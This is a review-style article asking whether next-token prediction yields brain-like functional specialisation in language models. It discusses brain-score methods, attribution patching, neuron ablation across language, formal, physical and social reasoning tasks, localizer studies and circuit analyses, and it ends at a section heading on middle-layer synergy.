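# Does next-token prediction on web text converge to brain-like network organisation? Evidence and objections

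## The hypothesis and how models are compared with brains

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or word piece is. Engineers start with random connection strengths and adjust them over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, until the probabilities are accurate. Human brains are instead shaped by evolution, through the genome, and by what each person learns in life. The convergence hypothesis holds that, despite these different origins, a network trained to predict text develops an internal organisation that resembles, in some respects, that of the brains of the people who wrote it.

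Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* presents a popular version of the idea. It argues that evolution could not fit a native language or a mother's face into the genome, so it produced brains that learn, mainly by predicting the next piece of sensory input and correcting their errors. The essay draws a close but not exact analogy in which AI companies play the role of evolution and next-token prediction the role of sensory prediction. It adds that a system's training goal need not show up in its internal workings, since evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is just doing arithmetic. This leaves open how brains and language models do work internally, and whether they work in similar ways.

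### The argument from convergent evolution

Convergent evolution occurs when independent lineages evolve similar traits under similar selective pressures. Vertebrates and cephalopods both evolved camera eyes, and birds and bats both evolved flight. Complex traits like these are extremely unlikely to emerge twice without selection, so biologists treat the repetition as strong evidence that selection favoured them, as *Detecting macroevolutionary genotype–phenotype associations using error-corrected rates of protein convergence* explains.

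Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning to brains and language models. They ask which properties of the brain matter for intelligence and which are accidents of biology. Variation among people already rules out some properties as essential. A minority of people process language mainly on the right side of the brain with no apparent disadvantage, and some who have a whole hemisphere surgically removed early in life develop close to normal cognition. Functional specialisation, in which different parts of the system do different kinds of task, is a better candidate for a property that matters because it hardly varies between people.

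Studying brains alone cannot show why specialisation exists. Neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and reserving separate neurons for each kind of task keeps most of them inactive most of the time, so specialisation could be a way of saving energy. Language models face no such pressure, because their training objective does not penalise active units. If they specialise along the same lines, then specialisation does not require a need to save energy.

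For the inference to go through, three things have to hold:

- The two systems face a similar problem.
- The trait arose independently in each.
- The measurement did not create the resemblance.

Han and colleagues illustrate the similarity of the problem with the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. Doing it well may take deduction to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning about motives, and some physics to judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains do something comparable. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* defines it as the view that the brain constantly tries to predict events and uses the errors to revise its predictions.

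But people acquire language through interaction and several senses at once, while the models learn from text, a difference that *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) stresses. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, put at three to five orders of magnitude below a large language model's training text. So people and models face only partly similar problems, and the similarity is probably greater for following a written story than for learning to talk.

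Biologists have learned to worry about whether similar traits arose independently. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* points out that two beetle species with the same shape and foraging style may both have inherited the shape from a common ancestor, which would make the match weak evidence of adaptation. *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* stresses that no two lineages are strictly unrelated, since all life shares ancestry. The requirement of independence therefore applies to the origin of the trait.

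Some of the design of language models was inspired by the brain. The artificial neuron dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the human nervous system, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, note that the designers of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, drew on attention in the neocortex. Neither idea included a separate component for grammar or arithmetic, so these influences seem to pose no problem for claims about specialisation. They matter more if attention itself is counted as a point of convergence. A bigger concern for claims of convergence is that the training text was produced by human brains.

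Researchers usually infer resemblance between a language model and a brain from a statistic at the end of a long analysis, rather than observing it directly. Choices made during the analysis can create a false appearance of resemblance. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed three widely used sets of recordings and traced several influential findings to such choices.

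Even if all three conditions hold, the conclusion is modest. *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence* raises the possibility that a trait may recur because the lineages share a limitation that keeps better solutions out of reach for both. Chance can also produce a match. The number of independent origins is also small. If six language models agree with one another but all are transformers that learned from overlapping text by the same procedure, they are closer to one independent origin than to six.

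### Three claims that share a name

People use "convergence" for at least three different claims about brains and models.

One claim is that the two systems have similar **representations**. They encode the same distinctions, so sentences that have similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend toward a shared statistical representation of reality, even when their training objectives and types of data differ.

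Another concerns the **division of labour**: tasks share machinery in the model if they share it in the brain, and use separate machinery if they don't. Han and colleagues test this.

The most demanding concerns the **mechanism**: both systems reach their results by the same computational steps.

None of these guarantees the others. A network could handle arithmetic and grammar in separate parts and still encode numbers in a way no brain does. Two systems can also have similar representations but reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models' representations are similar mostly in the layers that process the input, before an answer is formed, and that they are most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

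In research on the inner workings of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "weak universality" to mean that models share algorithms and "strong universality" to mean that they also share representations, since the same algorithm can operate on different representations. In the debate about brains, however, shared mechanism is the harder claim to establish. Evidence of shared representations is comparatively easy to collect, and researchers disagree about whether it reveals anything about mechanism. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match in representations can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but cannot by itself identify one. He is criticising a paper by Nastase and colleagues, who by his account grant this point but then describe language models as a possible "fully mechanistic model" of language.

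Ohmae and Ohmae are among the strongest proponents of a shared mechanism. They argue that the neocortex and the transformer both build a model of the world by learning from prediction errors, and that both use attention to combine information over time. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of an article on language models and linguistics, also predicts convergence to similar mechanisms, partly because researchers have found striking parallels between artificial networks and the visual system. One of those critics, Resnik, accepts that models and people may behave alike but doubts that the similarity extends to their algorithms.

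On the sceptical side, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that brains and networks share some representations but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict any strong claim of universality. It also notes that models with very different architectures and training now match neural data about equally well, which makes it hard to tell from these comparisons which model is most like a brain. *Linguistics and Human Brain* attributes most of the resemblance to similar function and sees little evidence that the mechanisms are equivalent. A middle position holds that the convergence is real and comes from structure in the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) leans towards this view for neural networks in general.

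Nobody in this dispute claims that models have the brain's cells, wiring or energy use. Ohmae and Ohmae themselves note that the neocortex is full of recurrent loops and receives its input in sequence, whereas a standard transformer takes in a whole passage at once and passes it forward. They also note that the transformer's pattern of connections does not reproduce that of cortex.

Which claim is true matters in practice to people who ask whether AI systems will think like humans. If the brain's division of labour carries over to models, researchers can use human neuroscience as a first guide to where to look inside a model. If independently trained models share representations, findings about one may transfer to others, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. Even so, *Xeno-Interpretability* observes that many models could converge on distinctions that have no good translation into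 human concepts, which would make the models hard to interpret. Neuroscientists could also benefit from the comparison. Han and colleagues propose using models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then checking the prediction in a scanner.

### What a language model computes

During training the model reads a text token by token, a token being a word or word piece, and at each position gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average surprise at what actually came next:

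L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, t runs from 1 to T, and p is the probability that the model assigned to the true next token given all the tokens before it. *Super Tiny Language Models* (2024) describes this cross-entropy loss as the typical choice. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," a model that assigns "are" a probability of 0.8 after "cabinet" has a loss of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, at that position. If it assigns "are" only 0.05 because the nearby noun "cabinet" is singular, the loss is about 3.0. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

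The formula contains no term for internal organisation, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss even if they are organised differently. Any brain-like organisation would have to be a by-product of getting the probabilities right, of the architecture, or of how gradient descent searches. Chat models also go through later training, for instance on human feedback, so their organisation may not come from next-token prediction alone.

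Inside a transformer each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model that turns up often in brain comparisons, has 48 of them. Every layer adds two contributions to the vector. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

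The vector h at layer l is the vector from the layer below plus an attention output a and a feed-forward output f. Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several parallel heads compares the current token with the earlier ones, weights them by relevance, and brings in a weighted mix of their information. A head could thus carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to the position of "cabinet". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map. Han and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the units in the middle of this part. After the last layer, a further linear map produces raw scores, and a softmax turns them into the prediction, a set of probabilities that sum to one.

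The model's activations are the values that all these vectors and units take for a given text. Researchers compare these activations with the brain.

### Four networks in the human brain

Four brain networks matter for the comparison. Researchers find them with localizers, which contrast two kinds of stimulus to identify the areas that respond more to one than the other.

The **language network** is a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere. Researchers typically locate it by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read both under six task conditions. The comparison picked out the same areas in all six, though their locations varied somewhat from person to person.

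The **multiple demand network**, in frontal and parietal cortex, is active during many kinds of difficult task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) lists inductive reasoning, mathematics and novel problems among them, and Han and colleagues add logic and computer code. In the reading experiment, the network responded to sentences and nonwords alike as long as participants had a task to do.

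The **theory of mind network** handles reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* studied 43 participants' responses to stories, silent animations, films and an expository text. This network tracked material rich in mental states, with or without words, but tracked the expository text only weakly. The language network tracked material with words more strongly than material without them.

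The **intuitive physics network** covers premotor and parietal areas that are more active when people predict physical events than during other equally difficult tasks. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited* gives the example of judging how water will flow from a tipped pitcher and mentions that damage in these areas can impair mechanical reasoning.

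Some of the best evidence that language is separable from other kinds of thinking comes from people with brain damage. Xie and Alanwar recount that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other minds. The brain networks involved still interact constantly in ordinary life, so the separation is not absolute.

### From activations to a brain score

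Three recording methods supply most of the data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain in small cubes of tissue called voxels, but the signal lags several seconds behind the neurons. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the cortex. It is fast and precise, but requires surgery and covers only the areas under the electrodes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. It is also fast, but the sources of the fields are less certain. Samples can be tiny, and one ECoG dataset reanalysed by Hadidi and colleagues has only five participants, who read 52 sentences.

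The main tool for relating such recordings to a model is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's activations. A typical fMRI analysis goes like this:

1. Participants read or hear a text in the scanner, and researchers run the same text through the language model.
2. The researchers take the activations of one layer and line them up with the scans. Because blood responds late, they also add delayed copies. In the tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, the response at 30 seconds draws on features from 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds.
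3. For each voxel they fit a ridge regression, which finds the weights w that minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². Here y is the voxel's response over time and X holds the activations. The penalty λ keeps the weights small, so that the regression does not simply memorise noise.
4. They use the weights to predict responses to text that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. This correlation is the brain score.

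A raw brain score is hard to interpret because recordings contain noise that no model can predict. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, for instance by playing the same passage several times and measuring how much of a voxel's response repeats. If 25% of the variance repeats, a perfect model would capture exactly that part, and its correlation with a single recording would be √0.25 = 0.5. A language model with a raw correlation of 0.3 then gets a normalised score of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, or 60% of the ceiling.

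The same result in terms of variance is 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 36%, so readers need to know which quantity a percentage refers to. The ceiling is also an estimate. If the true ceiling were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the score would drop from 60% to 50%. A model at "100% of the ceiling" has predicted everything that the recordings reliably contain, which may be a small part of what the brain was doing.

A good score shows only that some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues put it. The regression can reweight thousands of features for every voxel, so a good score doesn't require any unit in the model to behave like a particular bit of cortex.

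Representational similarity analysis (RSA), described in *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), avoids the fitting step. Researchers record the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes in a brain region, then make a table of how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli (often measured as one minus their correlation). They make the same kind of table from the model's activations and correlate the two. If "the dog barked" and "the hound howled" lie close together in both systems, and both lie far from "the bank raised rates", the tables are similar for those sentences. Because RSA compares only the tables, researchers don't have to decide which voxel corresponds to which unit. However, the amount of convergence they find depends heavily on the choice of measure, and they disagree about which to trust.

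Both methods compare representations, and a single score for the whole brain can hide how functions are divided among its regions. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompting or further training to specialise language models in six domains, including numerical, social and spatial content. They then ranked the six "experts" in each brain region by how well they predicted its activity relative to the rest of the brain. Experts matched to a region's function ranked above chance on average in all eighteen combinations of base model, method and dataset, and significantly so in twelve. Yet overall prediction accuracy barely changed, so two models can have the same average brain score but fit different parts of the brain. Even a regional score doesn't show whether the model itself handles social and numerical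 reasoning in separate places. Testing that requires identifying the model's neurons that each task depends on and disabling them.

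## Separate circuits for language and for three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues looked for such neurons in 46 tasks. Eight of the tasks test language, mainly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic, and predicting what a few lines of Python code will print. Nine concern the physical world (does this object float or sink?) and nine concern people (how does Ali feel after winning?). Each group corresponds to one brain network. Arithmetic and code both engage the multiple demand network in people, so if models divide labour as brains do, arithmetic should share neurons with code and few with grammar.

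Every task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". The six models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where it answered both versions correctly, and dropped any task where fewer than 60% of pairs met this standard (guessing gives 25%). Average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in all four domains, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the results.

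### Attribution patching

The direct way to test whether a neuron matters is to swap its activation for the one it has on the other version of the problem and see how far the answer shifts. These models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each, and a separate run for every neuron would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For the pair 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 it works like this:

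1. The model processes "86 + 15 =", and the researchers record the activation of every neuron at the last token, just before the answer.
2. They do the same for "86 + 16 =".
3. They calculate m, the model's raw score for the answer 101 minus its raw score for 102.
4. A backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient of m for each neuron. This is how fast m would change if that neuron's activation changed.
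5. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations.

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ[86 + 15] − zᵢ[86 + 16]) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

Suppose neuron i has an activation of 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so swapping its activation should cut the lead of 101 over 102 by about 0.3. A neuron whose activation differs between 15 and 16 but doesn't affect the answer scores zero. The researchers add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about a thousand, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals.

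Attribution patching assumes that a neuron's effect is linear, which is only roughly true. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) say that a version of it for connections between components is often inaccurate, and they use a refinement that calculates the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Han and colleagues reply that attribution patching comes close to the best available methods on a standard benchmark. They also check its results by disabling the neurons.

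The subtraction in step 5 matters more for the interpretation. A neuron that responds to any two-digit sum has the same activation on both versions and scores zero, however important it is to the task. So do neurons that parse the question or track the requested answer format. If arithmetic and grammar shared all of these neurons, the method would miss the overlap. It also leaves out attention heads and every token before the last. It finds the neurons that determine which of two candidate answers the model gives, and these are only part of what a task requires.

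### Overlap between tasks

Han and colleagues compare two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both top sets by the number in at least one of them (the Jaccard index). This overlap averages 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each set contains 1,311 neurons, two tasks share about 300 neurons on average within a domain and about 76 across domains.

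Two random sets would overlap by about 0.05%. That model has about 1.31 million neurons, so a random set of 1,311 would contain each neuron with probability 0.001. Two such sets would share about 1,311 × 0.001 ≈ 1.3 neurons, out of roughly 2,621 in either. The overlap is the same for the other models because each set contains the same fraction of the model's neurons.

The cross-domain overlap of 3.0% is thus about 60 times what chance predicts. This baseline is too low, because the top neurons sit mostly in the middle and late layers and so come from a smaller pool. But even if all of them came from a tenth of the network, chance would produce an overlap of only 0.5%. Tasks as different as grammar and buoyancy seem to share a small core of neurons, which may do something general such as selecting among the options in a prompt. Even within a domain, two tasks differ in about 77% of their top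 neurons. The domains are separate in the sense that tasks overlap more within a domain (12.9%) than across domains (3.0%), but they aren't fully isolated, and none of them is a single block.

The contrast also depends on how many neurons count as important. The chance column here assumes random sets drawn from the whole network.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance |
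|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

At 5%, the within-domain overlap is only 1.4 times the cross-domain overlap. Han and colleagues note that larger sets necessarily overlap more, but by the simple estimate this accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2%. Their other explanation seems more important: the most influential neurons are specialised, while many kinds of task share a larger population of less influential ones.

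They also ran a clustering algorithm that grouped the tasks by neuron overlap without access to the domain labels. Its groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the domain boundaries reflect a real division in the models. However, the researchers set the number of groups to four, so the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

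### Disabling the neurons

For the causal test, Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons of one task while the model worked on another. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost in own domain | Points lost in other domains |
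|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The headline averages depend heavily on formal reasoning. Its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, and some of those tasks are near-duplicates, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the average loss is 19.1 points. Language is the most clearly separated domain. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the pattern goes in the expected direction but the difference in accuracy loss isn't statistically significant (p = 0.074 for damage to social neurons, and 0.146 for damage to other domains' neurons).

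The harsh ablation method also contributed to the size of these losses. The researchers replaced each activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried setting the neurons to their average activation, which removes information without adding a misleading signal. The within-domain loss dropped from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. Cross-domain losses were 0.6 points in each case. The damage was therefore still selective under the milder method, but it was much less severe and not comparable to a stroke that takes away most of a person's language.

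In a larger intervention, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of language neurons in the same model to zero and asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they zeroed the physical reasoning neurons instead, its sentences were well formed but its conclusions were wrong.

### What the controls rule out

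Tasks in one domain share vocabulary as well as a type of reasoning. Physical problems use words for objects and materials, and social problems use words for people and feelings, so neurons that respond only to the topic could produce the same four groups.

Han and colleagues partly address this by testing GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right on 77% of language pairs but on only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs, because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. Its neurons divided language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The prompts and analysis therefore do not produce four groups in every model.

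The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't show that reasoning ability creates the groups. If a model gives the same answer to the original and altered prompts, attribution patching has little difference to measure, so one would expect a weak result. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, which probably represent topics in more detail.

As a second control, the researchers clustered the tasks by four measures of how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning, and checked how well each clustering recovered the domains. The adjusted Rand index was 0.04 for the input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B, 0.12 for word frequencies, 0.36 for static word embeddings, and 0.39 for embeddings from SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences. All are well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap.

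In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure. The coefficient was 0.14 with the SBERT control, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others, so sentence meaning accounts for a fair part of the effect. A tougher test would control for representations from the middle layers of the large models themselves, which already combine topic and context.

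These measures also cover only the prompts. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, while buoyancy problems end in "floats" or "sinks". If a late-layer neuron raises the probability of numbers in general, its effect would mostly cancel in the subtraction. But neurons that make particular numbers more likely than others might cause the arithmetic tasks to group together without doing any arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested something close to this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*

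Researchers had five models of up to 8 billion parameters solve problems such as "2 * 1 + 3" in digits and in words. In another task, the models only had to spell out the same expression ("two times one plus three"). The circuits for the two calculation tasks resembled each other despite the change in vocabulary. The circuits for calculating and for spelling out were less alike, even though the expressions were identical. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the separation between circuits for arithmetic and language. Nobody has run an equally careful test for physical or social reasoning.

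### Instruction tuning and the choice of domains

Han and colleagues attribute the specialisation to gradient descent on next-token prediction. But all six of their large models are also instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. GPT-2 is the only model in the study without this extra training, and it lacks the finer division. The researchers cite earlier work in which instruction tuning left a model's circuits largely intact, and they may well be right that it makes little difference. Running the same 46 tasks on the untuned "base" versions would test this. Without that test, the study shows only that models whose training began with next-token prediction become specialised.

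The domains come from neuroscience. This is reasonable for testing a prediction about brains, but a different set of tasks might reveal divisions that cut across these four domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template with two worked examples, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. This could raise circuit overlap among the physical tasks, and perhaps also between physical and social reasoning.

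The study includes no brain recordings either. Han and colleagues assigned each task to a network based on what that network generally does, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tried in a scanner. Sourati and colleagues do use recordings. Their "experts" fit the matching brain regions better, while control models fine-tuned on stylistic changes such as pirate English showed no similar improvement. This supports a link between the content domains and the brain, but it concerns representations and doesn't locate any neurons.

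### Localizers applied to language models

Earlier work borrowed the localizer method from neuroscience. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models sentences and lists of non-words, then picked out the units whose activations differed most between the two. Disabling those units harmed language performance more than disabling the same number of other units. Han and colleagues report mixed results when AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the approach to reasoning.

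A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, was less successful. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find theory-of-mind units, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs. For the multiple demand network, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then set the top 1% of units to zero.

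This did no more damage than disabling random units. On a mathematics benchmark, disabling the *least* responsive units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, disabling units from the arithmetic localizer did more harm than disabling those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

One possible reason is that a localizer measures how strongly a unit responds, and a unit can respond strongly without affecting the output. Hanna and colleagues also object that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, so a search for large differences tends to pick them up. Setting these neurons to zero can ruin a model's performance regardless of what they do. Attribution patching is less affected by both problems because it takes into account each neuron's effect on the answer.

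Ten stories per condition may also be too few. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) generated 100 per condition, covering games and moral judgements as well as false beliefs, and did find causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. Their results suggest that models use some of the same units for pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. There is evidence of the same sharing in people. The negative findings of Jamaa and colleagues are therefore probably due more to their localizers than to the models.

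Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied a localizer to grammar by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 English constructions in seven models. When they split a construction's sentences in half and ran the localizer on each half, 63% to 95% of the units were the same. Disabling a construction's units lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Different forms of agreement, such as subject with verb or determiner with noun, shared many units. But constructions involving quantifiers shared very few, even with one another, and no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 constructions.

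Five of the eight tasks in Han and colleagues' language domain test agreement. A sixth asks for the plural of an invented word after a number, which also requires the noun to agree. The 9.9% overlap they found could therefore come largely from a circuit for agreement. In people, by contrast, the language network responds to both syntax and word meaning, as Hanna and colleagues note.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), by a separate group of researchers, describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model retell Cinderella like a patient with a particular type of aphasia. A classifier trained on patients' speech guided the search, which succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts. The heads for different types of aphasia overlapped substantially. A search that continues until the classifier detects the target aphasia can show that such heads exist, but it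 is weak evidence that the model has the same parts as a brain. The paper also cites work by Roll and colleagues, who concluded that the errors of damaged models do not really resemble aphasia.

### Circuits in base models

Hanna and colleagues provide more direct evidence about next-token prediction because their five models (2 to 8 billion parameters) had no instruction tuning. They compared five "formal" tasks, which test the rules and words of a language, with five "functional" tasks, which use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can do the task nearly on its own.

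To test a circuit, they run the model on the original input but feed every connection *outside* the circuit with activations from the altered input. They then calculate its faithfulness:

F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_full − m_altered)

Each m is the model's preference for the correct answer. Suppose the full model favours "are" over "is" by 0.80 in probability, and by −0.60 when the subject becomes singular. A circuit that favours "are" by 0.59 has a faithfulness of 1.19 ÷ 1.40 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85, which on average contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

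The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal and a functional one. Nearly all of these overlaps are larger than chance, but there is hardly any sign of a common language circuit. The split between formal and functional tasks was clearer when the researchers applied one task's circuit to another task. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

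Hanna and colleagues found a much weaker separation than Han and colleagues did. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines abilities that the brain keeps separate, which would explain why functional tasks have little in common, but not why formal tasks overlap so little. For formal tasks, the selection probably matters, since Hanna and colleagues included fewer kinds of agreement. Their models were also much smaller, and they counted connections where Han and colleagues counted neurons. With so many differences, it is hard to say how much instruction tuning contributes. For models trained purely on next-token prediction, the evidence supports a partial separation of language from other abilities, but no one has yet tested the division into three kinds of reasoning.

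Kisako and colleagues used the same circuit-finding method and reached a firmer conclusion about arithmetic. Circuits for arithmetic did poorly on grammar tasks, and vice versa, even when the tasks had a similar structure. For example, a circuit for finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" could not find the innermost phrase of a sentence, nor did the reverse work.

They warn that circuits with low overlap are not necessarily independent. A few connections may be very important for several tasks, and counting shared connections gives these too little weight. They also found that the circuit for working out the order of operations had little in common with the circuit for calculating. Models may do arithmetic through a collection of shortcuts, without parsing the expression as a person would. In that case, language and arithmetic would be separate in both models and brains, but models and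 brains would do arithmetic differently.

### Does the ranking method matter?

Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the type of ablation but ranked neurons in only one way. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows why that could matter. It audits several claimed parallels with the brain in 17 models, from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. One test looked for Chinese-specific and English-specific neurons, so it does not address language versus reasoning.

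When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, a relative of attribution patching, disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Disabling the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked neurons in nine models by how differently the neurons responded to the two languages, as a localizer does, and each effect was significant in seven. Whether a model seemed to have separate English neurons therefore depended on how they defined a neuron's importance.

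A weaker claim did hold up with the gradient-based ranking. When the researchers combined the results for both languages, all 17 models showed significantly more damage to the targeted language. If the same is true of Han and colleagues' domains, the broad separation should hold under a different ranking method, but comparisons such as "language is more separate than physical reasoning" might not.

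### Specialised neurons without specialised regions

In the brain, neurons with similar functions often lie close together, which is why a stroke can damage language and spare arithmetic. Neurons in an ordinary transformer have no location. Shuffling the neurons within a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, would leave every prediction unchanged. Next-token prediction alone therefore can't favour placing similar neurons together. Han and colleagues' domains in fact occupy many of the same layers.

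Researchers who want brain-like regions have to give the model's units spatial positions. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of tissue. With standard localizers, the researchers found areas that respond to language, to demanding arithmetic and to other people's beliefs. Selectivity was strong for language (d′ = 1.39, roughly the difference between the average responses in standard deviations), moderate for arithmetic (0.54) and slight for beliefs (0.15). Selectivity was also greater for language than for social reasoning in Han and colleagues' ablations, but Han and colleagues note that the 2026 topographic study did not test whether the areas overlap or whether the model needs them.

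### Why a network would specialise

Even partial separation in language models suggests that specialisation can arise without a need to save energy, though that need could have contributed to specialisation in brains.

Han and colleagues favour interference as the cause. If the same neurons handled grammar and physics at once, the two signals could garble each other. Learning could also suffer, because a weight change that improves arithmetic might damage what the network had learned about people's motives. Dividing the work among different neurons reduces both problems, which affect both brains and models.

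Other networks fit this account. Han and colleagues cite a vision network that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two subnetworks, and small recurrent networks that developed separate groups of neurons for separate tasks. These examples suggest that a network doesn't need human-written text to specialise, but none of them tests interference directly. Specialisation may instead arise because different tasks depend on different facts, which a network has to store somewhere. Neurons that store knowledge about buoyancy would then be of little use for syllogisms, even if sharing them did no harm.

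Training otherwise identical models on the same material, with the domains either mixed together or in separate blocks, could distinguish these explanations. The order should change how far the neurons separate if interference drives specialisation, but matter much less if the separation reflects only what the network has to learn.

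## Synergy in the middle layers of language models

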